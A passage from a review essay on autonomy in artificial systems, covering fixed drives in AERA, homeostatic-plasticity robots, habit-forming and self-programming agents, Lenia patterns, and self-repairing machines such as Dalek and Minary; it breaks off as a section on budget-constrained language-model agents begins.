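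Pei Wang, who developed NARS, argued that even a highly autonomous system needs an "invariant core". Thórisson and Helgason agreed, at least for low-level operating principles, because people need to be able to predict what the system will do. This supports fixing AERA's executive, but not necessarily its drives, since an engineer could build a machine that revises its drives according to fixed rules. Designers who want to control what the machine does still have a reason to fix the drives too, because a machine with a predictable way of changing its aims might end up with aims they dislike.

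Wang also observed that the same change can count as ordinary learning in one system and as a change to the learning process in another, depending on how each system stores its rules. This makes it harder to say how deeply AERA changes itself. Antonio Chella, a roboticist who later worked on AERA, complained that the architectures in the review stayed largely the same whatever happened to them. AERA does better because its skills consist of models that it adds and deletes. But the algorithms that build those models never change, so one could also describe AERA as a fixed learning system whose contents change.

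Thórisson's 2017 comparison between designers and evolution shows that a drive's outside origin does not by itself rule out autonomy. Animals did not choose their drives either, yet few people would deny that animals are autonomous. But the comparison does not show that AERA's drives belong to it in the way an animal's do. Hunger helps keep an animal alive, whereas collecting rocks serves the people who sent the rover.

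*A Theory of Foundational Meaning Generation in Autonomous Systems, Natural and Artificial* (Thórisson and Talevi, 2024) avoids the objection by defining an agent as autonomous if it can act on its own knowledge alone, without having to "call home" to a designer or teacher. The rover that switches from grasping to pushing meets this standard, even though people assigned its drives and all its other goals derive from those drives. But this definition no longer covers the rebuilding of motivations.

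Thórisson and Talevi also use drives to explain how information can mean something to a machine. In their theory, which has a rudimentary implementation, information has meaning for an agent through its effect on the agent's predictions, goals and plans. The agent must be able to trace this effect to its top-level goals through an unbroken chain of causal models, and the connection is only as strong as the least reliable model in the chain. A dust storm, for example, would mean something to the rover because it could block the route to the collection point.

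This resembles the enactivist idea of sense-making, except that the standard of evaluation comes from the assigned drives and not from the system's continued existence. Survival can still matter to such a machine because, as Thórisson and Talevi observe, a threat to an agent's survival also threatens every other goal it is pursuing. A rover could therefore learn to protect itself without being given a drive to survive, but only as a means of collecting more rocks. If a journey it would not survive served its drives best, the same reasoning would favour going.

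## Goals formed by neural regulation and by habit

AERA's code states its drives explicitly. Some researchers have instead built simulated agents with no explicitly coded goal. These agents come to pursue one thing rather than another because their artificial neurons keep their own activity within certain limits, or because the more often the agents do something, the easier it becomes to do again. Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as second-order constraints, which shape behaviour for a while and then dissolve. That description fits such agents better than it fits AERA. But the designers still fix something in advance, and it may itself be an implicit goal.

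Much of this work comes from the University of Sussex and uses evolutionary robotics. A program creates a population of random controllers, scores each one on a task and fills the next generation largely with altered copies of the best. The researchers choose the task and the scoring but leave most of the controller's internal workings to evolution.

### An agent that instructs itself

In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) began with a design they thought was wrong. Their simulated agent moved left and right beneath falling shapes. They evolved its neural network so that the agent caught circles and avoided diamonds when an external signal was 0, and did the reverse when it was 1. The best agents succeeded more than 85% of the time.

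A circuit of two neurons then replaced the external signal. The circuit oscillates while the agent sees nothing. When a shape comes into view, the circuit settles at a high or a low level, depending on where it was in its cycle, and this level becomes the signal. The agent therefore catches some circles and avoids others. Its choice depends on its internal state and on when and where the shape appears, rather than on an outside instruction.

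In a loose sense, this agent sets its own goals. Di Paolo and Iizuka disagree, because the circuit could work just as well from another room, sending its signal by remote control. A module that controls the rest of the system merely replaces a human operator. Spreading the module's work across the network would hide this problem without solving it. They conclude that autonomy is a property of how the whole system is organised, not a function the system performs.

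The remote-control argument is not decisive, since one could imagine moving part of an animal's brain to another room if the radio links were fast enough. A more serious weakness is that success or failure in catching a shape doesn't change how likely the agent is to pursue another, except through accidents of timing.

### Two lights and two ranges

Di Paolo and Iizuka's alternative uses homeostatic plasticity, in which a neuron's connections change only while its activity is outside a set range. Di Paolo tried this in 2000 with simulated robots that had evolved to approach a light while keeping their neurons within range. He then inverted their visual field, which had never happened during their evolution. The robots lost the light, their neurons left the range and their connections began to change. When some of the robots regained stability, they also regained the ability to approach the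 light, because evolution had linked the two.

*Toward Spinozist Robotics* (Iizuka and Di Paolo, 2007) describes a new robot with two wheels and ten neurons, each with a firing rate between 0 and 1. Four neurons receive input from sensors for two kinds of light, A and B, two drive the wheels, and the other four are internal. Each internal neuron is stable when its firing rate is between 0.15 and 0.40 or between 0.60 and 0.85. The researchers assigned one of these ranges to light A and the other to light B, and reversed the assignment for half of the internal neurons.

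Outside its stable ranges, a neuron changes each incoming connection by

Δw = η × z(sender) × p(z(receiver)),

where η is a learning rate that evolution sets for each connection, and z is a firing rate. The function p is zero inside a stable range, positive just below one and negative just above one. A neuron firing at 0.10 therefore strengthens its incoming connections, which tends to raise its activity towards 0.15. At 0.45 it weakens them, which tends to lower its activity towards 0.40.

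Iizuka and Di Paolo evolved a population of 60 controllers, sometimes with a single light and sometimes with both. When both lights were present, one blinked and the robot had to approach the steady one. Its score was

(F_D + F_P) × F_H,

where F_D measures how much closer it got to the target, F_P how long it stayed nearby, and F_H how far its neurons kept to the ranges for that light. Suppose F_D is 0.9 and F_P is 0.6. With an F_H of 0.9, the robot would score 1.35, but with an F_H of 0.5 it would score only 0.75 for the same movements. Evolution therefore favoured robots whose internal activity matched their behaviour.

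After evolution, the researchers made both lights steady, so that nothing indicated which one to approach. They presented 100 pairs of lights, one pair at a time, in random positions. The robot approached light B for about the first 25 pairs, then light A for about 35, and changed its preference four times in all. When the researchers turned off plasticity after the 20th or the 50th pair, the robot kept approaching the light it preferred at that point.

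### How firm was the preference?

To test how far the preference depended on the surroundings, Iizuka and Di Paolo swapped the two lights while the robot was on its way to light A, a journey of about 750 time steps. The robot turned and followed A to its new position if the swap came early, but after about 350 steps it went on to B, which was now close and bright.

In another test, the experimenters removed light A and put B in its place. During evolution, the robot had scored points for approaching any light that appeared alone, but it did not approach B when the swap came early. When they instead removed A and left B where it was, the robot did not approach B for most timings of the removal, although it could find A when A was the only light in that position. This is good evidence that the preference came partly from the robot's internal state.

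The strength of the preference also varied. Di Paolo and Iizuka took the robot's state at four points in the sequence and tested each state with many arrangements of the lights. At the 20th and 50th pairs, the robot went to its preferred light almost wherever they put it. At the 25th and 95th, when its preference was changing, its choice depended much more on the arrangement.

Di Paolo and Iizuka compare this to everyday life, in which people alternate between being absorbed in a task and being open to distraction. Someone who has put down a book may hear a car horn, look out of the window and decide to work in the garden. Evolution selects for stable behaviour, so evolved robots usually lack these open periods and hover around a target they have already reached.

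Through plasticity, the robot's own history keeps altering its connections, and these alterations help determine when its preference changes. If the robot had two fixed attractors, one for each light, only noise or an outside push could move it between them. Iizuka and Di Paolo analysed only one successful robot, and its approach to B was less stable than its approach to A. The experiment shows that preferences can form in this way, but it doesn't establish that they usually do.

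### Habits without a reward

The two-light robot evolved under a score for reaching lights. *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) presents a controller without such a score, in which habits strengthen themselves through repetition.

As a simulated robot moves, its controller records the states of its sensors and motors and how they were changing. Each record has a weight that affects its influence. When the robot later enters a similar state, the controller makes its motors change much as they did before. Patterns that the robot has repeated often and recently are therefore the most likely to recur. Repetition alone strengthens a pattern here, whereas many models of habit include a separate reward that strengthens some actions.

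Egbert and Barandiaran found that self-maintaining patterns formed under certain conditions and extended across the controller, the robot's body and its surroundings, since a robot can repeat a movement only if its surroundings allow it. Habits are precarious in this model because they must recur to persist. The robot's body is not precarious and would last just as long without habits.

### Evolving the parts instead of the agent

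Both robots are individuals because their designers made them so, which is the problem Froese and Ziemke raise about artificial evolution. In *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, Froese and Di Paolo (2008) suggested that researchers could get around this problem by using evolution to prepare suitable parts and conditions, then looking for an autonomous system that forms among them. Evolution would no longer have to select the agent itself.

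They tested the idea in a simulation they had built to study social interaction. In it, two parts move along a line, each controlled by an identical three-neuron network. Each part can sense whether the other is within 20 units but not which side it is on. Evolution favoured networks that brought the two parts into contact as far as possible from where they started. Because the parts face opposite ways, a simple rule such as "always move left" would drive them apart.

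The evolved parts find each other and travel together, repeatedly gaining and losing contact. Contact pushes each part's network towards one stable state, and losing contact pushes it towards another. Neither network reaches either state, because the other part's movement keeps changing its input, and the joint movement would end if either network settled.

Froese and Di Paolo then recorded one part's movement in a successful trial and replayed it to the other from the same starting conditions. The live part soon passed the recording, and the two moved off in opposite directions. Travelling together therefore requires each part to respond to the other.

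They compared the pair with several accounts of constitutive autonomy:

- **Varela's first criterion** is, in effect, operational closure. The two oscillating movements arguably meet it, since neither occurs without the other.
- **Varela's second criterion** requires the closed network to form a recognisable unit in the domain where its processes exist. Froese and Di Paolo judged that the pair fails, because the line contains nothing else for it to interact with and its travel has no clear effect on whether it remains a unit.
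- **Barandiaran and Moreno's account of autonomy in neural activity** requires both identity and agency. The pair fails here too, because agency requires behaviour that helps to maintain the system's identity.
- **Moreno and Ruiz-Mirazo's "basic autonomy"** requires a system to manage flows of matter and energy to build itself. The simulation contains neither.

The pair resembles the two programs that restart each other. Each part keeps the other moving, but neither produces the networks that generate the movement. Froese and Di Paolo proposed adding objects that the pair could interact with, so that its behaviour might affect its survival as a pair. This could meet Varela's second criterion, but not the requirement for material self-construction.

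### Sequences that become single choices

Georgeon and Riegler take constitutive autonomy to mean the perpetual development of an entity and its coupling with the world. They propose to achieve it through what they call motorsensory self-programming, in which an agent records patterns of interaction, simulates them internally and enacts them again. This lets the agent choose a learned sequence in one step.

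The IDEAL course teaches a simple version, in which the agent has a fixed program that can run learned sequences as instructions. In the example from the course's *Architecture of a recursive self-programming agent*, the agent has two actions, 1 and 2. An action gives +1 if it repeats one the agent has just switched to, and −1 otherwise. The sequence 1, 1, 2, 2 therefore gives −1, +1, −1, +1, while a third 1 in a row would give −1.

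The agent can succeed at most once every two steps. After each success, both actions lead to −1, so an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to prefer either. The agent therefore has to treat two steps as a unit. The relevant decisions come from the log in the IDEAL course's *Behavioral analysis of a self-programming agent*.

| Decision | What the agent does | Value | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
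| 14 | Action 1 | +1 | |
| 15 | Action 2 | −1 | |
| 16 | Action 2 | +1 | It records that the pair "2, 2" can follow a success with 1 |
| 22 | Action 1 | +1 | It is in the same situation as after decision 14 |
| 23 | "2, 2" as one choice | −1 + 1 = 0 | |
| 24 | "1, 1" as one choice | −1 + 1 = 0 | |

At decision 23, the agent scores its options from the outcomes it has recorded. Each single action scores −2 and the pair "2, 2" scores 0, so it chooses the pair. From then on, the two pairs alternate.

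The log labels the agent "pleased" at every decision from 23 onwards, but this exaggerates the improvement. The label applies whenever a choice has a total value of zero or more. A pair of actions worth −1 and +1 therefore qualifies, although the same actions chosen separately would have made the agent "pained" and then "pleased". The agent succeeded in 6 of its first 24 individual steps and in half of the later ones, which is the best possible rate.

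Learned pairs also let the agent find out whether a whole sequence is possible in its present situation, which it could not learn from a single action. A pair includes an expected result for each step. At decision 8, the agent tried a pair whose first step should have returned +1, but it received −1 and stopped. The IDEAL course's *The construction of reality in the developmental agent* explains that the agent then stores this failure as another possible result of attempting the pair.

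In *Artificial Interactionism*, Guillermin and Georgeon (2022) describe this as a change in the agent's coupling with the world. The motors and sensors stay the same, but the program's decision-making part deals with larger and larger units. Their more elaborate design has a spatial memory in which the agent can simulate interactions before choosing one. They demonstrated the approach with simulated sharks that can flap their fins in three ways. The sharks learn that they can eat violet tiles and that they bump into solid blocks.

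This is a modest form of perpetual development. According to the IDEAL course's *Implementing a self-programming agent*, the small agent makes bad decisions in environments that require sequences of more than two steps. Guillermin and Georgeon leave open whether an agent should be able to learn new primitive interactions, the basic units from which it builds its sequences. If it can't, it develops only by recombining the interactions its designers provided.

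### Structural change triggered by stress

An agent that is always changing may never keep a structure long enough to discover whether it works. Ran (2026), in *Learning Beyond Optimization*, argues that a system without an explicit objective should therefore change its structure only after evidence of trouble has built up. Ran's general model has three equations:

dx/dt = −∇V(x; θ) + noise

dθ/dt = m × g(x, θ)

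dZ/dt = Φ(Q) + Ψ − γZ

Here x is the system's rapidly changing activity and θ is its slowly changing structure, which shapes the landscape V that the activity moves through. The function g gives the direction of structural change. Z is accumulated stress, which fades at a rate γ. It rises when Q, a set of measurements of the activity, indicates trouble, and when structural change incurs a penalty, Ψ. In the simplest version, m is 1 while stress is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the structure changes only under high stress.

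Ran tested the idea on a small simulated network with a matrix of connections W. Its stress follows

Z(t + 1) = (1 − λ)Z(t) + λB(t),

where B, or "badness", is between 0 and 1. Badness is high when the network's activity is unusually slow and also lacks a consistent pattern. Changing the connections adds to it.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5. If badness stays at 0.8, stress climbs from zero and passes the threshold on the tenth step. If badness stays at 0.8 for only five steps, stress reaches about 0.33 and then fades, leaving the connections unchanged. A steady badness of 0.4 would never trigger a change, because stress would not exceed 0.4.

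Once stress passes the threshold, the network repeatedly applies

W ← (1 − ε)W + εW_target.

The target comes from correlations in the network's recent activity, so the connections move slightly towards whatever pattern that activity had. The episode ends after a set time, or earlier if stress isn't falling enough.

In the simulation, stress repeatedly built up and subsided. The overall strength of the connections stayed nearly constant for long periods, separated by short bursts of change. When Ran lined up the episodes by their starting points, stress peaked near the start and fell over hundreds of steps. In a second simulation, where the connections could change all the time, the network remained stable but drifted continuously, without distinct episodes.

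Some of this contrast follows from the design. Connections that can change only during episodes will be constant between them. Stress will also be high at the start of an episode, because high stress triggers episodes. The later fall in stress is more interesting, but it might have happened anyway, and the cost of changing the connections disappears when an episode ends. Starting episodes at random times, or raising stress without changing the connections, would have better tested whether restructuring relieved the stress.

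The network rebuilds its structure, as structural autonomy requires. But it has no surroundings to sense or act on, so it has no goals to rebuild.

### A fixed goal in disguise?

None of these models contains a line of code that names its current goal, yet each depends on choices its designers made.

| Model | What the designers fixed | What the model settles as it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-light robot | The stable ranges and the score for approaching lights | Which light to approach, and when to change |
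| Habit-forming robot | The rule that repetition strengthens a pattern | Which patterns become habits |
| Travelling pair | The score for making contact far from the start | The timing of each part's movements |
| Sequence-learning agent | The basic actions and the value of each result | Which sequences to learn and use |
| Stress-driven network | The definition of badness and the stress threshold | When to change, and towards what pattern |

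One way to look for a hidden goal is to ask whether changing the fixed part of an agent would make it pursue something else. By this test, the values in Georgeon's agents are hidden goals. If the +1 and −1 were exchanged, the small agent would do well by repeating one action indefinitely. Sharks would seek out blocks if they gained from bumping into them. The values have much the same role as AERA's fixed drives.

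Guillermin and Georgeon accept part of this. They write that a designer who sets the values "indirectly defines what goals the agent will tend to reach". They still call the motivation intrinsic, because the designer specifies no state of the world that the agent must bring about. This leaves room for development. The IDEAL course describes two agents with the same initial program that both learned to catch prey, but in different ways after different experiences.

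The two-light robot is harder to classify. Moving a stable range from 0.15–0.40 to 0.20–0.45 wouldn't give it a new target, because the range has nothing to do with lights. The evolutionary score connects the two, but it is no longer present when the finished robot runs. The designers therefore gave the robot two possible goals through its evolution, but no rule for choosing between them.

Designers can influence an agent through its history in other ways too. Di Paolo and Iizuka describe an experiment by Tuci, Quinn and Harvey, who wanted robots to learn whether a light was near their target or far from it. Since each was true half the time, evolution produced robots that ignored the light, always moved the same way and found the target in half the trials. The researchers then gave early generations extra points for approaching the light. Later generations learned to use the light, even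 after the extra points had stopped. Someone who inspected only the final scoring rule would not see why the light mattered to those robots.

In Ran's model, the threshold affects how much trouble the network tolerates but not what the network becomes. The definition of badness is closer to a goal than the threshold. Ran criticises other learning rules that seem to have no objective but, under certain assumptions, reduce some hidden quantity. Ran's own network doesn't simply minimise badness, since its connections move towards recent activity and not towards whatever would lower stress most. But an episode ends early if stress fails to fall, so changes to the network still depend on a standard that Ran chose. That standard is debatable, because the general theory treats activity confined to a small region as a sign of trouble, while the simulation counts activity that hovers around one consistent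 pattern as healthy.

The rule in Egbert and Barandiaran's controller is the least like a goal, because it favours no behaviour until the robot has acted. But it provides no standard for judging a habit to be a mistake. A robot that circled forever would satisfy the rule as well as one that explored. Removing the designer's goal is therefore not enough to give an agent its own goal, and Barandiaran and Rama look for a standard in a web of habits that depend on one another.

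As with AERA's drives, an outside origin does not by itself rule out autonomy, since animals also have fixed parts that they did not choose. Di Paolo and Iizuka distinguish the robot from an animal by how its needs relate to its actions. Food fuels the metabolism that lets an animal search for food, whereas light supplies nothing to the robot's neurons. Evolution linked the light to the neurons only because the researchers rewarded the link. When its neurons leave their ranges, the robot loses only its current set of connections.

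For these reasons, Di Paolo and Iizuka conclude that their robot is "not yet" autonomous. They would prefer ranges that form through the agent's own history of interactions. This would remove one fixed part, but a designer would still have to supply the process that forms the ranges. They also leave open whether a system could create an identity in its behaviour without physically building itself.

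## Maintaining substrate, control and knowledge under perturbation

The two-light robot kept its neurons near their stable ranges but did nothing to keep its wheels or circuits working. A machine with constitutive autonomy would have to preserve its substrate, control and knowledge itself, without relying on its owners. Its substrate is the body, circuits and power supply it runs on, its control coordinates what the parts do and when, and its knowledge is the models and records it acts on. These three are easier to tell apart in machines than in cells, where one enzyme can be both part of the body and a means of controlling it.

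In the openly opinionated article *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy*, Lodwich (2016) treats autonomy as the ability to restore a structure after it has been disrupted. A broken leg heals, for example, but a crushed rock never regains its structure. On this account, restoration requires resources to reconfigure, a memory of earlier configurations and a mechanism for reconfiguring. The speed of adaptation also matters, because an environment that changes faster than a system can adapt may gain control of it.

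### A damaged joint, a stalled scheduler and a false model

For the substrate, a perturbation is any change in what the body can do, including wear, cold and loss of power. If dust gets into the elbow joint of a rover's arm, the rover can detect the problem by comparing the joint's commanded and measured angles, or from the extra current the motor draws. If it can't make a new joint, it can only compensate, for example by reaching with its shoulder and wrist.

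Some organisms do much better, even with damage that nothing in their history prepared them for. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes flatworms whose heads rapidly disintegrate in barium, which blocks the channels that carry potassium through cell membranes. The worms then change the activity of only a handful of genes and grow new heads that work despite the barium. An engineer could not give a rover this ability by listing faults and their remedies.

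The joint's failure also makes the rover's knowledge inaccurate if the rover assumes that its commands succeed. If the forearm is a metre long and the elbow stops 10 degrees short, the gripper ends up about 17 centimetres from its calculated position.

The failure can also spread to control. The scheduler, the program that decides which job runs next, may wait for the elbow to reach its commanded angle before starting another job. If the elbow never gets there, the scheduler stalls. Crashes, overloads and jobs that block one another also perturb control, and they can happen without physical damage.

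A stalled scheduler cannot detect its own stall, so engineers often add a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that restarts the computer unless the scheduler resets the timer every few seconds. The restart clears the blocked job, but the scheduler will stall again if it sends the same command to the same elbow. Until the scheduler recovers, the heaters may stay off long enough for the battery to freeze, and the rover's models go out of date because the rover is not recording anything.

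*Biological regulation* (Bich, Mossio and colleagues, 2015) describes regulation in organisms as second-order control. It acts on the core processes that produce and maintain the organism's components, and adjusts them when particular conditions change inside or outside the organism. The rover's watchdog also acts on another controller, the scheduler, but neither produces any of the rover's parts, and nothing in the rover would replace the watchdog if it failed.

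After the restart, the rover tries to lift several rocks, and none of them moves. It might form a new model in which rocks at this site are stuck to the ground. Its old model of the arm is also false now, although none of its stored data has changed. Knowledge can fail when the world or the body changes, as well as when data is corrupted.

These failures need different detectors. A checksum, a number calculated from stored data, can reveal corruption, but not whether an intact model still fits the world. Failed predictions can reveal a poor fit, as they do in AERA, but they may not show which model is wrong. The rover could find out by moving its empty arm and measuring the elbow. If it instead accepts that the rocks are stuck and drives the arm with more force, it will wear out the joint faster, so a fault in the substrate will have caused an error in knowledge that makes the fault worse.

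A fault can also have effects beyond the machine. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a factory robot whose broken sensors make it deliver packages to the wrong places. The warehouse system, other robots and human supervisors may then stop trusting it with deliveries. The paper treats this trust, like fuel and maintenance, as an operating condition that the robot needs in order to pursue goals, not as a goal itself. Enactivists would object that an organism's goals come from its need to meet such conditions.

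### Recursive self-maintenance

A rover with a stiff elbow and a cooling battery needs more than one way to keep itself going. Mark Bickhard made a similar point about autonomy in general by distinguishing self-maintenance from recursive self-maintenance. A self-maintaining system contributes to the conditions it needs to continue. A candle flame does this in only one way, so when the wax runs low, it keeps burning as before until it goes out.

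Vernon and colleagues explain that a recursively self-maintaining system can use different processes of self-maintenance in different conditions. A bacterium, for example, may keep swimming straight while the sugar around it increases and change direction when the sugar decreases. Swimming straight helps to sustain it only in some conditions, so by switching when they change, it maintains its ability to maintain itself. This is why Bickhard called the process recursive. The idea overlaps with adaptivity but emphasizes having several ways to persist more than detecting approaching breakdown.

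A rover that drives into sunlight on clear days and shuts down during dust storms also switches between ways of maintaining its charge. However, Bickhard's account concerns systems that would break down without a continual supply of energy or matter, and a rover's body would stay intact without one.

Vernon and colleagues use recursive self-maintenance to explain how constitutive and behavioural autonomy support each other. Living things are delicate, since stronger forces around them can easily disrupt them, and dissipative, since they run down unless they keep acquiring resources. Internal processes such as healing and metabolism counter both problems, but only in suitable surroundings, which the organism has to find or create through its behaviour. Nerves and hormones in turn prepare the body for that behaviour. For example, a mouse needs energy from its metabolism to flee from a cat,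 and it has to escape for that metabolism to continue.

For this reason, Vernon and colleagues argue that perception and action are linked primarily through the body's internal state, and only secondarily through patterns of stimulus and response. They also distinguish homeostasis, which corrects a deviation after it has occurred, from allostasis, which anticipates a need and prepares for it. For example, a homeostatic heater would switch on once the rover's battery got too cold. An allostatic heater would start before sunset and might warm the battery above its usual temperature so that it could survive a sudden drop in temperature.

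Anticipation makes the substrate more dependent on knowledge. The homeostatic heater needs little more than a working thermometer, but the allostatic one also needs a forecast. If the forecast can override the thermometer, a false prediction of a warm night could let the battery freeze. Vernon and colleagues offer a schema for a cognitive architecture rather than a working machine, and they call it a significant challenge to find out how far artificial systems could replicate these mechanisms.

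### Self-maintaining patterns in a cellular automaton

A robot's designers normally give it a finished body. According to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, few models explicitly address how a body gets built, although this was part of the vision behind the first European conferences on artificial life. In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025) looked for simulated bodies that form and maintain themselves.

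A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update their states by the same local rule. Hamon and colleagues used a version called Lenia, in which each cell holds a value between 0 and 1. At every step, the rule combines the values around a cell and converts the result into growth or decay. A pattern moves by growing at the front and dying away at the back, so it lasts only while growth and decay stay in balance. Most rules produce patterns that vanish, spread across the grid or stay where they are.

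The researchers also placed obstacles on the grid, which wipe out any part of a pattern that enters them. They then searched for combinations of a rule, with 132 adjustable parameters, and a starting pattern:

1. The search program tried 40 random combinations and recorded where each pattern's centre of mass ended up after 50 steps.
2. It chose a target position, usually a little further away than any pattern had reached, and started from the recorded combination that had come closest.
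3. It adjusted this combination by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce an error. Here the error was the difference between the final pattern and a disk at the target. In four out of five rounds, the program made random changes first and used fewer steps of gradient descent.
4. It tested the result with 20 arrangements of obstacles, recorded it and chose another target, for 120 rounds in all.

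Only the far half of the grid contained obstacles, so the program found patterns that could hold together and move before it looked for patterns that could also survive collisions. Hamon and colleagues counted a moving pattern as robust if it survived at least 95% of a set of obstacle tests. They based this measure on a definition by the cognitive scientist Randall Beer, which uses the share of all possible perturbations that a self-producing system can survive, but Lenia allows far too many perturbations to test them all.

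The researchers ran the search ten times and compared it with a random search that used the same number of simulations.

| | Directed search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | About 117,000 | About 117,000 |
| Combinations evaluated | 1,600 | 117,000 |
| Stable moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| Robust moving patterns | 261 | 20 |

For the same number of simulations, the directed search found about 16 times as many stable moving patterns as the random search, and 13 times as many robust ones. The raw success rates, about 30% of combinations against 0.03%, exaggerate this advantage because the directed search needed many simulations to produce each combination. Most of its successes also started from earlier ones, so the most useful measure of its reliability is how many runs found at least one robust pattern, which was nine out of ten.

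Hamon and colleagues then ran the ten best patterns through 45 further tests, with ten trials of each. The patterns almost always survived among up to 48 obstacles, and updating the cells at irregular times did not harm them. Fast-moving obstacles and heavy noise destroyed more of them. When the researchers erased part of a pattern, it regrew and changed direction. The patterns get around obstacles in the same way, since a collision deforms the pattern and the regrowth turns it, without any separate sensor or controller.

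These results partly meet Froese and Ziemke's principle that a system should generate its own identity, because nobody drew the patterns' boundaries in advance. But the substrate makes it easy for the patterns to persist. They do nothing to maintain the grid or its rule, and no obstacle can damage either. They also need no food, and they can replace lost material without taking it from elsewhere because Lenia does not conserve mass. Hamon and colleagues suggest adding a need for food and conservation of mass. The tests show that the patterns are robust, since they recover well from collisions, but not that they are adaptive, which would require detecting a collision before it happens.

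### Dalek's repairs

Unlike a Lenia pattern, the software machine described in *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) keeps a separate record of the form it regains and uses it for repairs. Dalek consists of small programs that exchange messages and belong to groups called channels. Each channel has a ledger, a permanent record of its messages and of the programs that have joined or left it. One channel also keeps a description of what the whole machine should contain.

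Dalek's basic design comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who described a self-reproducing automaton in 1948. A constructor builds components by following a description, a copier duplicates the description for offspring, and a controller directs them both. Dalek adds a language model that writes new components and a compiler that tests them.

In one experiment, Xie stopped the machine, deleted a channel's ledger and restarted the machine. Dalek derives its current membership from its ledgers, so the channel no longer existed. The constructor compared the machine with its description and rebuilt the channel with the same program and connections. But the new ledger was empty, so the machine did not recover the history stored in the old one.

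In another experiment, three of these machines were supposed to check on one another and restart any that stopped. Xie stopped one, and a second machine detected this but failed to restart it because of an error in its own code. Xie sent the second machine a diagnosis and the faulty code. Its language model wrote a corrected program, and the second machine installed it, retired the old program and restarted the stopped machine.

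Xie also removed a machine's controller, which left it unable to reproduce. The language model received a specification of what a controller should do but not the old code. It wrote a new controller that worked differently from the original, and the machine then produced an offspring. The offspring inherited the new controller and used it to produce a third generation.

Every repair had a fixed target from the start. Xie makes this part of the definition of self-maintenance, in which a machine uses its own means of construction to restore a target that comes from its description, its history or an outside specification. Dalek cannot determine its own target. If a faulty constructor entered the wrong component in the description, later repairs would preserve the mistake.

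Dalek found the missing channel by itself, but a person diagnosed the faulty program and specified the new controller. The two repairs that used a language model were each run only once, so they show that such repairs are possible but not how often they would succeed.

The machine cannot repair some failures. All requests to change the machine go through one component in the constructor's channel. If that component dies without a successor, nothing can install a replacement, because the request would have to go through the dead component. A message that crashes the runtime, the program that delivers messages and runs the components, is just as serious. Because the machine's records survive the crash intact, it restarts, finds the message still unprocessed, delivers it again and crashes again.

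Dalek maintains much of its control and knowledge but not its substrate. A host computer supplies processing, storage and networking, and Dalek does nothing to secure them, unlike an agent that pays for its own computing. A machine also cannot change its own runtime, although its offspring can inherit a modified one. Xie demonstrated this inheritance with a harmless change that added a mark to every ledger entry.

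### Minary

*The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (Connor and Defant, 2026) makes the bolder claim that a much simpler system, Minary, is the first provable model of an autopoietic building block for computing. Minary contains a fixed set of "perspectives", each with a fixed competency, between 0 and 1, for judging each of several topics. A perspective responds to a signal with the signal minus its competency, plus an adjustment, which is a running average of the gaps between the group's average response and the perspective's own.

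Suppose one topic has two perspectives, with competencies of 0.9 and 0.5 and no adjustments yet. A signal of 0.7 produces responses of −0.2 and 0.2. Their average is 0, so the gaps between the average and each response are 0.2 and −0.2. A signal of 0.3 produces responses of −0.6 and −0.2, with an average of −0.4, and the gaps are again 0.2 and −0.2. The signal affects every response equally, so it cancels out of what the system learns. Connor and Defant regard this as a closed, self-referential loop. They prove that the adjustments settle into a stable statistical pattern from any starting point. In this example, the adjustments settle at 0.1 and −0.1.

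The adjustments would return to these values if someone reset them to zero, but nothing would replace a deleted perspective. If someone changed the competency of 0.9 to 0.5, nothing would restore it, and both adjustments would drift to zero. Minary produces its adjustments but not the perspectives, the competencies or the rule that updates the adjustments.

Connor and Defant quote Maturana and Varela's definition, which requires the components to regenerate the network of processes that produced them. Minary's adjustments do not regenerate that network. Their return to stable values is more like a pendulum coming to rest, Nave's example of stability without goals. The cancelling of the signals shows only that they leave the learning process undisturbed, not that the system repairs any disturbance. Dalek is much closer, since it can at least replace some of the components that do its work.

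### Backup and redundancy versus self-production

Engineers have long used backups and redundancy to help machines survive failures. A backup is a copy of data that a working system can restore, and redundancy means including spare components that can take over when others fail. Both can preserve control and knowledge very well, and redundancy can also protect the substrate, but neither is self-production.

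A rover that carries two spare motors for its elbow can survive two motor failures but not three, however well it switches between them. A rover that could make motors would have no such limit, provided it could find the materials. But its motor-making equipment would also wear out, and spare equipment would only postpone the problem. The rover would have to make that equipment too, using parts that the equipment helped to make.

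Hofmeyr's *A biochemically-realisable relational model of the self-manufacturing cell* describes the circle of production through which cells escape this regress. No part in the circle is a spare for another. Cells also have redundancy, since most human cells carry two copies of most genes, but they make new copies of both when they divide.

The difference is clearest when nothing has gone wrong. A rover with its backup system disconnected carries on as before until the next fault, but a cell that stops making enzymes starts to decline at once. Froese and Ziemke describe this as the contrast between "being by being" and "being by doing", and the philosopher of biology Nicholson draws a similar one.

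By this standard, Dalek's rebuilding of the deleted channel resembles restoring a backup, because the description already contained the channel's program. Writing a new controller is different, because the language model did not have access to the old code. Organisms can also reach the same result with different parts. Pezzulo and Levin describe newts with artificially enlarged cells, whose kidney tubules have the normal structure but contain fewer than the usual eight to ten cells. If the cells are large enough, a single cell bends around to form the tube. Even inventive repair is not self-production, however, since Dalek's programs do not wear out while the constructor is idle, and a machine that has been switched off can stay on a disk until someone restarts it.

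Whether a machine produces itself also depends on where one draws its boundary. Lodwich suggests that vacuum cleaners are autonomous as a kind if the system includes their users, because people find them useful and keep having more made. The same reasoning would make a rover part of a self-maintaining system that includes its engineers and their factories. In that case, though, the larger system produces the rover.

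## Language-model agents that must keep themselves running

Unlike Dalek, which did nothing to secure the computer it ran on, some newer agents have to pay for theirs and stop when the money runs out. Each consists of a large language model and software that repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions it writes and saves some of the results. The model retains nothing between sessions, so anything the agent learns has to be saved in files.

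### Six agents on a budget

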